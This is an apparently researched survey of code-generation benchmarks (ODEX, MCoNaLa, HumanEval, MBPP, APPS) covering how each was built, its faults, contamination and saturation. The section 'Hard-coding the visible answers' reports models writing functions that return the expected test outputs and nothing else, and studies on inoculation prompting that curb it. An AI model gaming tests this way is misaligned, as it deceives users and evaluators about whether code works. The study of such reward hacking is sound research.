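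The scores from 30.11 to 33.41 in the earlier table therefore don't establish which of those systems was best. Some of the gains may still be real. In the comparison with programmers, reranking raised TranX's BLEU score by only 1.7 points but raised the programmers' rating by nearly five.

Evtikhiev and colleagues nevertheless expect text-based scores to remain useful. Tests take a lot of work to write, and they give every failing answer the same result even though some are easy to fix. For the request "Get rid of None values in dictionary d", an answer that keeps an entry only `if v` fails because it also removes zeros and empty strings, but a programmer could correct it in seconds. `list(d.values())` also fails, but it is further from correct because it drops the dictionary's keys and keeps the None values.

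### ODEX: adding tests to the snippets

Xu and colleagues had already suggested running the answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, did this with ODEX, a set of 945 tasks from CoNaLa and its multilingual counterpart, MCoNaLa. Most snippets can't run alone, because they use variables or libraries that the rest of the program would provide. Four students with strong Python skills therefore turned each snippet into a function with the missing variables as inputs, added the necessary imports, wrote tests and checked that the reference passed them.

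Tests for such varied code need workarounds. If a snippet sends a request to a website, the test simulates the website's reply. If a snippet picks a random number between 3 and 5, the test checks only that the result is in that range. Some libraries also need their own way of comparing results. For example, Python's `==` compares two NumPy arrays element by element and doesn't give a single yes or no.

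ODEX covers 79 libraries, and 53 per cent of its tasks use at least one, whereas 155 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions use none. The strongest Codex model that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 47 per cent on the English tasks. All the Codex models did worse on tasks that used libraries, and for complex libraries such as matplotlib, which draws charts, pass@1 could fall below 10 per cent.

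Wang, Zhou and colleagues used tests to compare BLEU with correctness on tasks like CoNaLa's. Passing and failing answers had almost the same BLEU scores. Across whole models, BLEU tracked pass rates somewhat better, although it didn't reproduce the ranking exactly. BLEU may therefore reveal a large difference between two systems, but a user can't tell from it whether a particular snippet works.

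ODEX has its own weakness, an average of only 1.8 tests per task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that pass rates barely changed when they used one randomly chosen test per task, and concluded that one is enough for most requests. But they removed less than one test per task on average, so we can't tell from their comparison how many errors a larger set of tests would have caught.

*DocPrompting* (2022) also changed CoNaLa by redividing the pairs so that every validation and test example uses at least one function that never occurs in the training pairs. A system can't succeed just by reusing functions from its training examples. The paper still used BLEU for the full test set, but it also measured pass@k on 100 examples.

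### MCoNaLa: requests in Spanish, Japanese and Russian

MCoNaLa contains 896 pairs, with 341 from the Spanish version of Stack Overflow, 210 from the Japanese and 345 from the Russian. For each language, Wang, Cuenca and colleagues hired one native speaker who knew Python to select questions, find matching code and rewrite the requests. They wanted to include Portuguese but couldn't find an annotator. The set is too small for training, so systems learn from the English pairs and use either machine translation or a multilingual model.

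The best system, TAE, averaged 7.28 BLEU across the three languages, compared with 33.41 in English. Wang, Cuenca and colleagues suggest that English has an advantage because it resembles Python more closely, but there are other possible causes. Machine translation sometimes mistranslated key terms, as when "key/value pairs" became "key/significant pairs" in Russian. The Spanish snippets, on which TAE scored 2.39, are also more than twice as long as the English ones.

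Codex's results on ODEX, which took many of its tasks from MCoNaLa, show a much smaller gap. The strongest Codex version had a pass@1 of 47 per cent in Spanish, 41 per cent in Japanese and 52 per cent in Russian, against 47 per cent in English. Codex is a far larger model than TAE, so the change of grading rule can't explain the whole difference. The questions also differ between languages, so neither benchmark isolates the effect of the language itself.

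### Use since 2023

ODEX remained in use after CoNaLa's BLEU ranking lost its importance. *StarCoder* (2023) used it to test an openly available code model on a wider range of libraries, and found that the model had a substantial lead over its competitors on tasks that required those libraries. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, still cites both ODEX and MCoNaLa, but the leading models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published CoNaLa scores. Newer benchmarks mostly run the code, and several of the 2025 benchmarks listed in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025) use pass@k.

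## HumanEval: Python functions from a docstring

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021 to test Codex, a family of language models they had trained on code. It has 164 tasks, each requiring a complete Python function, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per task. The prompt contains any `import` lines the function needs, followed by its signature (the function's name and inputs) and a docstring, which usually includes a few examples.

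The tasks involve text handling, basic algorithms and simple mathematics, and Chen and colleagues compare some of them with easy questions from programmers' job interviews. They illustrate the range of difficulty with three tasks:

| Function | What it must do | Chance that one sample from the largest Codex model passes |
|---|---|---|
| `incr_list` | add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 |
| `solution` | add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list | 0.17 |
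| `decode_cyclic` | undo an encoding that moves the first character of every three to the end | 0.005 |

The prompt for `decode_cyclic` contains the code of the encoder, which turns `abc` into `bca`. The reference solution runs the encoder two more times, because three rotations return three characters to their original order. An answer from Codex instead moves the last character of each group of three to the front. Both programs pass the test, which encodes 100 random strings and checks that decoding restores them.

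### From prompt to verdict

The docstring of another task, `words_string`, describes a function that splits a string of words separated by commas or spaces and returns the words as a list. For "Hi, my name is John", the function should return the five words without the comma. The model receives this prompt and continues it from the end of the docstring.

Chen and colleagues use nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent. This excludes very unlikely tokens, any of which could break a program.

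A model may keep writing after the function is complete, adding a second function or code that prints a result. The software therefore ends the generation when the model produces a stop sequence, a specified piece of text. The lines inside a Python function are indented, so an unindented line normally marks the function's end. Chen and colleagues stop the model when it starts an unindented line with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or the comment sign `#`.

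The software then joins the answer to the prompt and runs the tests. Suppose the model wrote `return s.split()`. This splits the string only at the spaces, so the first item is "Hi," with the comma still attached, and the answer fails. Chen and colleagues print eight Codex answers to this task. Four make this mistake, and one passes. On the task of recognising prime numbers, three of eight pass. Four of the five failures treat 1 as prime, even though the docstring gives the correct answer for 1.

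OpenAI's grading program records each answer as "passed", "failed" or "timed out". OpenAI disabled the line that runs the model's code, so users have to find it and read the security warning next to it before they can grade anything. OpenAI also warns in its instructions that correct programs may fail if the computer runs out of memory.

Chen and colleagues' own sandbox used gVisor, which imitates a computer's resources so that a program doesn't access the real machine directly. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those that controlled the experiment.

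### Why the tasks are handwritten

Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files that they had collected from 54 million public GitHub projects. If they had taken the test problems from the web, the training files might well have contained the solutions. They found more than ten public projects with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site whose problems make up part of APPS.

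They therefore wrote all 164 tasks themselves, though they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that a problem is new. Adding 1 to every number in a list, for example, is so basic that many GitHub files probably contain code for it. The protection was also temporary, because OpenAI published the tasks and their solutions on GitHub, where the developers of later models could collect them as training data.

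### First results

With one attempt per task, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none of the tasks, the openly available model GPT-J solved 11.4 per cent, and the largest Codex model solved 28.8 per cent. With 100 attempts per task, Codex solved 70.2 per cent. The paper's detailed results give slightly different figures for GPT-J and for 100 attempts. They also cover smaller models and Tabnine, a commercial tool that completes code as programmers type. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

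| Model | Parameters | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine (largest free model) | not given | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 20.4 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 46.8 | 72.3 |

The smaller Codex model in the table did slightly better than GPT-J, although it has only a twentieth of the parameters, probably because only about 8 per cent of GPT-J's training text was code from GitHub. Training Codex on ordinary English first didn't improve its results, but it shortened the training on code. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory programming course to solve more of the tasks than Codex.

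A made-up example shows how strongly extra attempts favour a higher sampling temperature. Suppose that at a low temperature a model solves task A in 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves task B, because it keeps producing the same wrong answer. At a higher temperature its answers vary more, and it solves A in 60 per cent of attempts and B in 5 per cent. Its average scores on the two tasks would be:

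| Temperature | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 50 |
| High | 32.5 | 99.7 |

With one attempt, the higher temperature reduces the chance of solving A more than it increases the chance of solving B. With 100 attempts, the model is practically certain to solve A at either temperature, and even a 5 per cent chance per attempt makes at least one success on B almost certain.

Chen and colleagues suspected that much of the code on GitHub, such as configuration files and scripts, was poor preparation for writing single functions. They therefore fine-tuned Codex on tasks in HumanEval's format to produce Codex-S. About 10,000 tasks came from websites for programming contests and interview practice. Another 40,000 came from open-source projects, where the researchers recorded each function's inputs and outputs while the project's tests ran. To remove unclear or impossible tasks,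 they had Codex try each one 100 times and discarded those it never solved. Codex-S solved 37.7 per cent of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 77.5 per cent with 100.

To pick one of the 100 answers without using tests, Chen and colleagues chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which is roughly the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Codex-S solved 44.5 per cent of the tasks this way, a clear improvement on a single attempt but only a small part of the gain possible when tests are used to choose among the 100 answers.

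Codex also had trouble with long descriptions. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks by chaining simple operations on a string, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. The researchers considered this unlike human programmers, who can usually chain more operations if they can chain two.

### Faults in the prompts

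Task 47 is to write a function that returns the median of a list. Its docstring gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15. In order, the numbers are −10, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 1000, so the median is the average of 6 and 10, which is 8. The reference solution and the test both use the correct value, so a function can pass only if it contradicts the example in its docstring.

In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) report that ChatGPT-3.5 also answered 15 when they asked it about this task in December 2023. They take this as a sign that the model had seen HumanEval during training, though a single answer is weak evidence.

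A broader check of the prompts comes from Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, who examined nine benchmarks. They read 132 of HumanEval's prompts and found these faults:

| Fault | Share of prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Style differs from other prompts in the set | 88.6 |
| Docstring has formatting errors | 22.0 |
| Spelling or grammar mistakes | 17.4 |
| Function's name doesn't match its purpose | 9.1 |
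| Description isn't in a docstring | 2.3 |
| Description is unclear | 1.5 |
| Example is wrong | 1.5 |

Most of these faults are cosmetic, such as signatures that state input types in some prompts but not in others. Misleading function names are a little more serious. For example, `skjkasdkd` adds up the digits of the largest prime in a list, and `fizz_buzz` has nothing to do with the well-known exercise of that name.

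Unclear descriptions and wrong examples could mislead even a careful programmer, but each affected only two of the 132 prompts, and it is debatable whether one of the examples is wrong. The docstring for the task `longest` shows no output for an empty list. Siddiq and colleagues argue that it should show `None`, Python's value for "nothing", but the examples imitate a session at Python's interactive prompt, which displays nothing when a function returns `None`.

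There was some reason to expect faulty prompts to lower scores, since Chen and colleagues had found that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtly buggy code, even with an instruction to write correct code. Siddiq and colleagues tested the effect on HumanEval by correcting the prompts and running five models on both versions. With all faults corrected, GPT-3.5's pass@1 rose from 24.9 to 27.5 per cent, but CodeGen-2.5's, an open model, fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent. On a Java version of the tasks, all five models did worse with the corrected prompts.

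These results are hard to trust. GPT-3.5 scored 87.6 per cent on the original Java prompts, more than three times its score in Python, so something probably went wrong in the Python runs. When the researchers corrected only the misleading function names, every model failed every attempt at the affected tasks in both languages, as would happen if the tests still called the functions by their old names. The study gives a useful count of the faults but does not establish how much they affect scores.

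Prompts with mistakes are at least realistic. Siddiq and colleagues also found at least one problem in 198 of 371 conversations in which developers had asked ChatGPT for Python or Java code. The most common problems were unclear requests and spelling or grammar mistakes, followed closely by missing context, such as a description of related parts of the program. HumanEval barely tests how a model handles missing context, because its functions don't depend on a larger program.

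The wording of a prompt can matter even when the prompt contains no mistake. In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) created 12,834 variants of HumanEval's prompts by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms, changing the number of examples and having another model paraphrase the descriptions. They then gave the variants to five models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

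One of the tasks is to list all prefixes of a string from shortest to longest. When Wang and colleagues added that the function should avoid the empty string, a model's correct answers rose from three in ten to six in ten. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be chance, but they also report large differences between original and altered prompts across the whole set. Extra examples often had little effect, and typos in variable names sometimes improved the results. HumanEval has only one wording per task, so a model might score higher or lower with other, equally reasonable wordings.

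### HumanEvalNext

Koohestani and colleagues presented HumanEvalNext, a revision of the whole set, in the February 2026 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. They found that earlier improved versions of HumanEval had kept many of its faults. Some, for example, had added tests but used incorrect reference solutions to calculate the expected outputs, so a correct program could fail.

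The revision took more than 100 hours. The researchers corrected wrong or slow reference solutions, fixed the language of the docstrings and made the descriptions match the code. They stated the input types in every task, whereas the original did so only in the first 30. They also removed some examples from docstrings that had many.

They also added tests with negative numbers, zeros, empty inputs and unusual symbols, and tested the limits stated in the descriptions. One original task, for instance, specifies a list of 1 to 100 items. Testing its limits would mean trying lists with 0, 1, 100 and 101 items. In HumanEvalNext, the code checks such limits explicitly, so that a model can't ignore them. The number of tests roughly doubled:

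| | HumanEval | HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in total | 1,325 | 2,551 |
| Average per task | 8 | 16 |
| Median per task | 7 | 11 |
| Fewest for any task | 1 | 4 |
| Tasks with fewer than five tests | 34 | 2 |

An independent reviewer then spent 16 hours checking the changes. As a result, the researchers redesigned 1 per cent of the tasks, added tests to 9 per cent and made small language corrections to 15 per cent. When they reran the models, nine of the ten scores changed by at most two percentage points, and the tenth fell by five.

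All ten models were openly available and had between 3 and 15 billion parameters. Their pass@1 scores were:

| Model | HumanEval (%) | HumanEvalNext (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nxcode-CQ | 87.23 | 51.22 | 36.01 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 87.20 | 10.98 | 76.22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 80.22 | 58.54 | 21.68 |
| StarCoder2 | 77.40 | 43.29 | 34.11 |
| Magicoder | 76.80 | 53.66 | 23.14 |
| Artigenz-Coder | 75.60 | 53.66 | 21.94 |
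| StarChat2 | 73.80 | 43.29 | 30.51 |
| CodeGemma | 60.40 | 41.46 | 18.94 |
| CodeLlama | 50.60 | 29.88 | 20.72 |
| Stable Code | 30.72 | 1.83 | 28.89 |

The average fall was 31.2 points and the median 26.0. DeepSeek-Coder rose from third to first in the ranking, and Nxcode-CQ dropped from first to fourth.

Koohestani and colleagues made some tasks harder while they repaired the set, partly because scores on the original had become so high. A model can therefore lose points because its old answer was wrong, because the task has changed or because the new task is more difficult. The totals don't separate these causes, so we can't conclude from them that 31 per cent of the original passes were undeserved.

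Koohestani and colleagues suggest that leaked tasks or other flaws in HumanEval may have inflated some original scores, such as CodeQwen1.5's. That score also looks doubtful because CodeQwen1.5 scored 41.5 points lower on HumanEval+, which keeps the original tasks and adds many more tests, while no other model lost more than 17.4 points. Without CodeQwen1.5, scores fall by an average of 26.2 points on HumanEvalNext.

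The two sets of scores may also come from different procedures. With one attempt at each of 164 tasks, a model that solves 50 scores 30.49 per cent and a model that solves 51 scores 31.10, so Stable Code's 30.72 isn't possible. DeepSeek-Coder's 80.22 isn't possible either. All the HumanEvalNext scores fit a single attempt per task. A difference in procedure is unlikely to explain falls of 20 points or more, but it would make the exact figures less reliable.

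Koohestani and colleagues also automated their method, using an AI agent to rewrite the description, the reference solution and the tests. The model calls cost $5.28. Two reviewers compared the agent's tasks with the manually revised ones and, on average, slightly preferred the agent's. The reviewers still found docstrings that gave away part of the solution and reference solutions that relied on unintended assumptions.

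The ten models averaged 70.0 per cent on the original HumanEval, 38.8 on the manual revision and 21.6 on the agent's version. Harder tasks or new faults could lower the average, so the scores alone don't show that either revision is a better test.

### Saturation and continued use

In 2021, the largest Codex model solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval's tasks with one attempt at each. Koohestani and colleagues list two models with only 7 billion parameters at about 87 per cent, and report that recent models were scoring close to 100 per cent by 2025. HumanEval can therefore no longer distinguish between the leading models.

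Small differences between scores near the maximum mean little. If we treat the 164 tasks as a sample of all similar tasks, a score of 97 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.6 points in either direction. The faults in the set also matter more at this level, because a model at 98 per cent has failed only about three tasks. If one of these is Task 47, the model may have failed because it followed the example in the docstring.

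Models from leading developers still appear in HumanEval rankings. IBM's explainer *What is HumanEval?* (Caballar and Stryker, 2026) mentions a leaderboard that includes Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini and Gemma, and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

HumanEval remains more informative for small models. The ten in the HumanEvalNext comparison scored between 31 and 87 per cent on the original tasks. Researchers also experiment on the benchmark itself, as Wang and colleagues did by altering its prompts. Siddiq and colleagues chose it for their corrections because a public leaderboard already had results for more than 120 code models.

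It also takes little computing power to run. A model that attempts each task once writes only 164 short functions, and in OpenAI's example for its grading program, testing 32,800 answers took about 16 minutes. Koohestani and colleagues consider these low computing needs the main reason for HumanEval's popularity.

In July 2025, people downloaded the dataset about 82,000 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In September 2026, the page that OpenAI (2022) created there showed 300,374 downloads, but the two figures may cover periods of different lengths. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated software may fetch the same file many times. OpenAI last changed this copy in January 2024, without correcting the median in Task 47.

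## MBPP: basic Python exercises written by crowdworkers

MBPP contains 974 short Python exercises. Austin and colleagues at Google released it in August 2021, a month after HumanEval. Language models had done badly on programming-competition problems, and the team suspected that the cause was the wording, which often disguises the algorithm needed. They wanted plain descriptions of tasks that an entry-level programmer could solve.

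For each task, a crowdworker supplied a short statement, a single function that solved the task, and three tests that the function passed. The function had to run on its own and could not print anything. The statement had to be concrete enough for another person to turn into code without asking questions. Google let the workers consult the internet, so some tasks may closely resemble exercises already online.

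The tests are `assert` statements, lines of Python that raise an error if a condition is false. One task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its tests require `check(70)` and `check(23)` to return False and `check(73)` to return True, since the reverse of 73 is 37 and 2 × 37 − 1 is 73. Google's largest model solved this with the comparison `n == 2*int(str(n)[::-1])-1`, which turns the number into text, reverses the text and turns it back into a number.

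Austin and colleagues labelled a random sample of 100 tasks, giving some more than one label. Of these, 58 were mathematical, 43 involved lists, 19 involved text and 9 involved sequences of whole numbers. The median reference solution has five lines and the longest has 50. Tasks 1 to 10 serve as worked examples, 11 to 510 are for testing, 511 to 600 for validation and 601 to 974 for fine-tuning.

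### What the tests add to the statement

In the original format, the prompt describes the model as an expert Python programmer, then gives the problem statement and all three tests. A few solved tasks usually come first as examples. The grading program then runs the same three tests on the model's code.

The tests also supply details that the statement leaves out, including the function's name. If the tests call `check` and the model has given its function another name, a correct solution fails. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, measured this effect on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. With 128 attempts per task and no function names in the prompt, the model solved 12.45 per cent of 257 MBPP tasks (32 tasks). In a separate run with the names supplied, it solved 79.38 per cent (204 tasks).

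Inputs and outputs can be just as hard to guess. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, give the example of a function that finds lowercase letters joined by an underscore. A programmer might reasonably return True or False, or the matching text, but the tests require the string "Found a match!" or "Not matched!".

Uniyal and colleagues gave five models only the statements and counted a task as solved if any of 25 attempts passed. They then rewrote the statements to make them clearer, and added alternative sets of tests that accept other reasonable inputs and outputs. The share of tasks solved was:

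| Model | Original MBPP (%) | Clearer statements (%) | Alternative tests (%) | Both changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.88 | 65.88 | 78.54 | 88.20 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58.15 | 63.52 | 74.46 | 84.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.09 | 66.31 | 75.11 | 83.91 |
| Phi | 54.72 | 61.37 | 69.53 | 81.12 |
| Mistral | 41.42 | 47.00 | 54.94 | 63.95 |

The alternative tests helped every model more than the clearer statements did, which suggests that many of the rejected functions computed the right result but returned it in the wrong format. However, some of the gain may come from lenient tests. Uniyal and colleagues added test sets after reading the models' programs, and some of these sets accept loose answers. For example, a function that should return the most frequent item in a list can also return how often it occurs and still pass.

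Once the prompt contains one test, the other two seem to add little. In 2021, Google's largest model solved only three more tasks with all three tests in the prompt than with one, probably because a single test already gives the function's name and the form of its inputs and output. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports much larger effects on a different set of tasks, but it compares prompts with tests against prompts without any. With all the tests shown, each model passed 213 to 230 tasks it had failed without them, and failed 32 to 49 it had passed. The gains were almost as large when the prompt explicitly restricted the use of the tests.

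### Hard-coding the visible answers

A model given the tests can hard-code the expected outputs, writing them into its program instead of calculating them. Austin and colleagues found an example in a task to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, which have the form n × 2^n − 1 (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). The tests expect True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. The model's function returns True only for 383, so it passes all three tests but wrongly rejects every other Woodall number.

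Austin and colleagues rarely saw this, and most of the solutions they checked with harder tests passed those too. The model may not have known what a Woodall number is. Three years later, Uniyal and colleagues still listed this task among GPT-4-turbo's failures when the model was given only the problem statement.

Further training can make models hard-code answers regularly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives examples on HumanEval from models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. One model, asked for a function called `sum_squares`, wrote one that returns 6 for `[1, 2, 3]` and 14 for `[1, 4, 9]`, as the visible tests require, and 0 for anything else.

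*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adapted MBPP to measure this behaviour by putting one test in the prompt and hiding the other two. An answer counts as hard-coded if it passes the visible test but fails the others. This rule misses some hard-coded answers. For example, if the visible test were the one with 383, the faulty Woodall function would count as correct, because both hidden tests would expect False.

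Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on hard-coded answers. In some training runs, they added an instruction to the prompts saying that the code should work only for the test shown. This was meant to teach the model to hard-code only when asked. When tested without the instruction, the models trained with it hard-coded less often and solved more tasks than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts.

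Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the experiment with three larger open models. They also tried replacing the English instruction with a new token. They first trained the token to stand for the unwanted behaviour, used it in the fine-tuning prompts, and removed it from the finished model's vocabulary so that no user could type it. On tasks that were not in the training data, the models hard-coded this share of their answers:

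| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With English instruction (%) | With new token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The models trained with the instruction wrote correct code for 60 to 67 per cent of the tasks, and those trained with the token did so for 56 to 65 per cent. Both methods also mix examples without hard-coding into the training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

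The English instruction has a weakness because a user can type it again. When Africa and Holmes typed the instruction or a close variant, the models trained with it hard-coded 76 to 81 per cent of their answers. With the token method, the figure was 30 per cent for Qwen and 10 per cent for OLMo, but 74 per cent for Gemma. Gemma had hard-coded 97 per cent of its answers on request even before fine-tuning, so its result may largely reflect a tendency to follow instructions.

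### The first scores

Austin and colleagues tested models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters, trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Some of the web pages contained code, but the researchers had not specifically collected source code files, whereas OpenAI had done so for Codex.

"Program Synthesis with Large Language Models", which introduced MBPP, sampled 80 programs for each test task at a temperature of 0.5. In its best-known result, the largest model solved 59.6 per cent of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any of the 80 programs passed. This figure corresponds to pass@80. Fewer than 17 per cent of the individual programs passed, which corresponds to pass@1.

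The gap is so wide because many of the solved tasks had only one or two passing programs. Austin and colleagues defend the more generous measure by arguing that software could run the tests and discard the programs that fail, but this again assumes that the user has tests.

The number of solved examples in the prompt also affected the result:

| Examples in the prompt | Programs that passed (%) | Tasks solved by any of 80 programs (%) |
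|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 43.2 |
| One | 15.3 | 55.2 |
| Two | 15.1 | 59.0 |
| Three | 16.8 | 58.4 |

The prompt without examples gave only the function's name, so the lack of examples may not explain the whole drop in the first row. The differences between two and three examples are small enough to be due to chance. Austin and colleagues attribute the gap between these figures and the 59.6 per cent they report elsewhere to variation between runs.

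The choice of examples also affected the results. The model solved about 60 per cent of the tasks with one set of examples, but far fewer with many others. It sometimes copied irrelevant details from the examples, such as a particular data structure, and some sets led it to write long, repetitive programs. Short examples that used external libraries worked best. The headline figure appears to come from the best set. Because the researchers compared the sets on the test tasks, that figure may slightly overestimate performance on new tasks. The model solved 66.4 per cent of the tasks with at least one of the sets.

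Each time the number of parameters doubled, the share of tasks solved by at least one of the model's programs rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. Fine-tuning on just 374 tasks added about 10 points for most model sizes.

The largest model rarely had trouble with Python itself. More than 63 per cent of its failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong result. It often failed tasks that combined several steps, such as finding the longest palindrome that can be made by deleting characters from a string. It also tended to solve a more familiar problem than the one given, such as returning the largest digit in a list when asked for the largest number that the digits can form.

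People could often correct such mistakes with a short hint. Austin and colleagues had participants work with the model on 50 tasks, giving up to four one-sentence hints per task. The model solved 30 per cent of the tasks without hints, 55 per cent after one hint and over 65 per cent after four. One task was described as finding the most common words, but the tests required only the top four, in descending order. The tests were in the model's prompt, but its code didn't meet this requirement until a participant explained it.

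The researchers also used MBPP to test whether their largest 2021 model could predict a program's output. It was much worse at this than at writing short programs. Given a reference solution and an input, it predicted the output correctly only 16.4 per cent of the time. It did better, at 27.2 per cent, when it was given two examples of inputs and outputs instead of the code.

### The edited subset

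Despite the instructions to the crowdworkers, some statements were vague, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle. Some functions had odd signatures, such as one that took a list and its length as separate inputs. Austin and colleagues therefore checked part of the set by hand, dropped some tasks and edited others. The resulting subset has 426 tasks with conventional signatures, clear statements and matching tests.

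They compared the two versions on 100 tasks that appear in both. They had changed the statement, the tests or both in 71 of them. Every model did better on the edited version:

| Model size (parameters) | Original tasks solved (%) | Edited tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35 | 45 |
| 68 billion | 48 | 61 |
| 137 billion | 63 | 79 |

The largest model solved 16 tasks in the edited version that it failed in the original, and none the other way round. About two of those 16 had no edits, so chance explains a small part of the gain. Most of the useful changes to statements added a missing detail, such as the need to flatten a nested list before adding up its numbers. Some changes to the tests allowed for rounding when comparing decimal numbers or ignored order when it didn't matter.

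The editing covered only part of the benchmark. In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined errors that GPT-4 and other strong models made on MBPP and attributed 18.82 per cent of them to flaws in the tasks. Unclear statements accounted for 10.59 per cent, and missing requirements or incorrect tests for 8.23 per cent. These percentages would fit 16 errors out of 85, so the sample may have been small.

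### MBPP in 2026

Researchers still use MBPP, but not always with the same tasks. Some use the 500 original test tasks, and others use the 257 test tasks in the edited subset, usually called "sanitized" MBPP. MBPP+, a version with many more tests, has 378 tasks, and *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026) reports that only 224 of them are among the 257. A model's scores on the three sets can therefore differ even if nothing else changes.

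The prompts also vary. *LightMTP* (2026) keeps the original format, with three tests in the prompt and tasks 2 to 4 as solved examples. The model writes its solution between two markers, and the software discards anything after the second marker and stops programs after five seconds. The study's error breakdown covers the 90 validation tasks, not the 500 test tasks. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses all 500 test tasks but includes only the first test in the prompt, which makes it harder for a model to pass by hard-coding the expected answers.

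Evaluations also differ in how much the software repairs an answer before testing it. A model may surround its code with explanations or leave out the line that names the function. The software in *EpiCaR* (2026) searches the answer for code and adds that line if it is missing, so it can pass answers that a stricter program would fail.

Some researchers don't always run the code. In *CHORD* (2026), a study of how to detect false model output, an evaluator compares the answer with the reference solution and the tests when the code can't be run. Judging code by reading it can be very inaccurate, as Fetanat found with two fine-tuned versions of Qwen. For unknown reasons, 63 to 67 per cent of their answers were not valid Python, mostly because of stray closing brackets. For one version, which gave 128 answers per task, a larger Qwen model acting as judge approved at least one answer for 96.44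 per cent of the HumanEval and MBPP tasks, but only 28.27 per cent of the tasks had an answer that passed the tests. The missing function names explain some of this gap, but discarding the invalid programs alone lowered the judge's figure to 66.51 per cent.

Published scores rose quickly in the first two years. Van der Vleuten (2023), in *Dr. Boot*, a master's thesis, reproduces a table of pass@1 results that includes these models:

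| Date | Model | Parameters | pass@1 on MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | CodeGen | 16.1 billion | 35.3 |
| April 2022 | PaLM-Coder | 540 billion | 47.0 |
| May 2023 | StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 52.7 |
| June 2023 | phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 55.5 |

Phi-1 has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as PaLM-Coder but outscored it after training on a small amount of code and text chosen or written to resemble textbooks. The models' own developers reported most of the scores and may have used different prompts, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

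By 2024, strong models all had similarly high pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP, according to Dai and colleagues. Comparable MBPP scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Most recent results come from experiments on smaller open models. One of these, Fetanat's 79.38 per cent, was obtained with 128 attempts per task, so it can't be compared with the pass@1 scores from 2022 and 2023.

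## APPS: problems collected from coding websites

APPS, the Automated Programming Progress Standard, contains 10,000 Python problems, about 60 times as many as HumanEval. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test models the way companies test job applicants, by describing a problem in ordinary language and running the program written in response. The descriptions average 293 words and the human solutions 18 lines.

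One problem gives a string of digits and asks how many of its substrings, or unbroken stretches, form an even number. For 1234, the answer is six (2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234).

### Collecting and sorting the problems

The problems come from websites where programmers practise or compete, mainly Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. An appendix to the paper also lists CodeChef, HackerRank and LeetCode. Students on the team collected the pages from late 2020 to early 2021 and spent six months refining them.

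For each site, they wrote a parser, a program that extracts the text of a problem while keeping its lists, sections and formulas intact. They converted formulas that were images to LaTeX, a text notation for mathematics, and dropped problems that couldn't be solved without a figure.

The same problem can appear on several sites, so they also searched for duplicates. They turned each problem into a list of numbers that gives the most weight to words common in that problem but rare in the others. They then shortened the lists and measured how closely any two pointed in the same direction. Two copies of a problem with slightly different wording would score close to the maximum.

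The finished set has 131,777 tests and 232,421 human solutions, or about 23 solutions per problem. Hendrycks and colleagues split the problems into 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, favouring problems with many tests for the test set. Test problems have 21.2 tests on average, which leaves about five per training problem.

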